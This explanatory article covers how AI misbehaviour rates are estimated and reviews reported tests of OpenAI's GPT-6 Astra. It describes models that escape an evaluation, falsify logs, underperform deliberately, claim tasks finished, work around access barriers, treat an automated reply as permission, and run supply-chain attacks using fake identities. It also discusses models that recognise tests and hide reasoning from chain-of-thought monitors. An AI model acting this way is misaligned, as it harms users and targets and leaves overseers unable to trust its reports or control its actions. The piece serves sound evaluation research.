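Outside researchers can't usually see a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the simulation with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies, and a grader checked them for 19 categories of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with estimates from at least roughly 200,000 real conversations per model.

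The forecasts were rough but informative, with 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the rate in use. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, which covered three of the models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 using WildChat and 1.75 using recent private conversations.

The evidence is weaker for choosing between models. Using WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who picked the best of many candidates this way would often pick the wrong one.

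The forecasts were worst for six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report average errors about 37 times larger for these than for the others. A few extreme errors probably dominate that average, since nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of 11. WildChat also offers little material for testing agents because most of its chats are short. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two messages from the user.

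Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about rare, serious misbehaviour, or that common faults, such as making things up, determine both rankings. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and only the first would help a developer worried about rare failures.

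### How recognising a test distorts the estimate

Realistic prompts have another advantage, which is that models are less likely to recognise them as a test. Suppose the chat model fails at rate q when it believes that it is in real use and never fails when it believes that it is in a test. If it recognises a share t of the test prompts and mistakes a share u of real prompts for tests, then

measured rate = (1 − t) · q and true failure rate = (1 − u) · q.

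If q is 1 in 1,000, t is 99% and u is 5%, the measured rate is 1 in 100,000 but the true rate is 95 in 100,000. Training that raised t to 99.9% would cut the measured rate tenfold without preventing any failures in use. Realistic prompts bring t closer to u, which removes most of the error.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. These figures show what a model can recognise when asked, but not how often it thinks about the question unprompted or whether the answer affects what it does.

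Some evidence comes from the chain of thought. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examines "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. Williams and colleagues found it in 62% of GPT-5.2's replies in one group of alignment evaluations and 76% in another, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones.

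Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that this reasoning can become more common without any safety training. While OpenAI trained o3 to solve difficult problems, the share of alignment evaluations in which the model mentioned that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. They then compared the model before and after the rest of its training, which included safety training. The table gives the share of samples in three of the evaluations.

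| Evaluation | Metagaming, before → after | Misbehaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly on a test | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means that the model stopped thinking about the graders or only stopped writing about them. Training directly against such reasoning would make this harder to find out, for the same reason as training against any other monitor. They also warn that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new evaluations and then improve their models' scores on them. This can favour models that misbehave only when they expect nobody to notice.

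### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The table shows how often Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, misbehaved in tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

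| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted "honeypot" during hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing harm in simulated office work, without extra instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Causing harm in simulated office work, with a policy on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
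| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The honeypot test resembles the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and hid a second copy of the answer in a system they weren't supposed to attack.

OpenAI's best argument that the improvement is general is that Astra also improved on tests its training wasn't designed to imitate. OpenAI built the tests with blocked commands and access barriers after Astra's training had finished. It didn't build training tasks to imitate the honeypot either, although training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. If Astra had only learned to avoid particular test situations, its scores on new ones shouldn't have improved so much.

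A result from Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, supports this. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. The task has little in common with hacking, so training aimed at the Hugging Face incident wouldn't obviously explain the difference. But Apollo had only three days to test, and Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it used. Apollo therefore doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence in either direction.

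### The case that training removed symptoms

Critics interpret the same table differently. Misbehaviour disappeared in the tests most like the July incident, the honeypot and the message board, but fell only by about half in the broader coding simulation. One would expect this result if OpenAI had trained away the failures it knew about without removing their cause.

The comparison with Sol may also overstate Astra's progress. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, so part of Astra's improvement could be a return to an earlier level.

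The pattern in the table could appear whether or not the training taught something general, because even general training usually has its largest effect on situations close to those it covered. The fall from 64% to 19% on an unfamiliar test is hard to explain if nothing carried over, but the remaining 19% shows that much of the problem persisted.

The coding simulation is the most useful of OpenAI's tests for estimating a rate because it starts from real tasks. The grader flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. If both models were equally likely to cause each case, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 times, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the difference. The 95% interval for Astra's flagged rate is about 43 to 88 per 100,000 tasks.

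Test recognition doesn't easily explain the fall in serious cases either. Astra showed signs of recognizing the test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. This can't rule out that a model recognized the test without putting it into words.

A bigger concern is that the grader may catch a smaller share of Astra's failures than of Sol's. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this test from the models' chains of thought, and it also found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. To explain the whole improvement, the share caught for Astra would have to be less than half the share caught for Sol (34/73 is about 0.47). Such a large drop seems unlikely for conspicuous acts such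 as deleting data, which a monitor can often recognise from the actions alone, but it is more plausible for subtle deception.

OpenAI has since qualified its claims. At launch, its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than Sol. Six days later, the company revised the system card to explain which tests it had built after training and to warn that finding no failures in a test doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

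### Comparing trained and unfamiliar attacks

The system card also allows a rough check on how well one kind of targeted training generalizes. OpenAI trained Astra to resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in outside material, such as a web page, and meant to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. The training used an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own tests, which also use GPT-Red's attacks, the success rate of prompt injections fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra.

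Gray Swan, an outside company, ran a test with 1,810 attacks from its own collection. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a threefold improvement. This result and the one for familiar attacks measure different things, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of overfitting. But together they suggest that the training helped against unfamiliar attacks, and that a developer who tested only familiar ones would greatly overestimate the improvement.

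OpenAI designs its jailbreak tests more carefully. Half of the prompts in each fixed set come from an attacker that OpenAI never used to generate training data. Comparing results on the two halves would directly show how much of an improvement carries over, at least to another automated attacker.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. AISI gave each model a difficult cybersecurity task in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool, so no real system was at risk.

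Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The classifiers that normally block such activity were off during the test. Astra created fake identities, deceived the software's developers and used invented accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

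This reverses the ranking from the honeypot test. It is the strongest evidence that Astra's restraint didn't carry over, because both tests involve hard hacking problems and forbidden targets.

Several details favour OpenAI. In the version of AISI's test that the system card describes, Astra completed attacks in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra also often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. But an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

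The 29.2% reflects ability as well as willingness, because a model has to be good at hacking to complete an attack. AISI later found that Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Some of the gap between the models may therefore come from attacks that Sol attempted but couldn't finish.

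AISI says the main limitation of its results is that Astra could recognise the simulation. Astra often considered that its environment might not be real. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded this, the test would exaggerate the danger, whereas the usual worry is that a test understates the danger because models recognise it and behave well. But models from other developers have attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated isn't much protection.

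AISI based the test on earlier incidents, which it considers a valuable guide to what to test. It adds that a full assessment would also have to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

### The versions after Astra

OpenAI suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI did so because the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer's own measurements can therefore lead it to halt a release despite a strong commercial reason to go ahead.

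OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two weeks before AISI published its results for the simulated company network, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. GPT-6.2 Astra also broke into the network every time. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

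AISI had told the models to break in, so these results don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its scope better than the version OpenAI shelved. They do show that each failure to stay within scope could now cause more harm. If OpenAI improved GPT-6.2 Astra using the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, passing them would be weak evidence that the problem is gone. New tests would then be needed to show whether the improvement is general.
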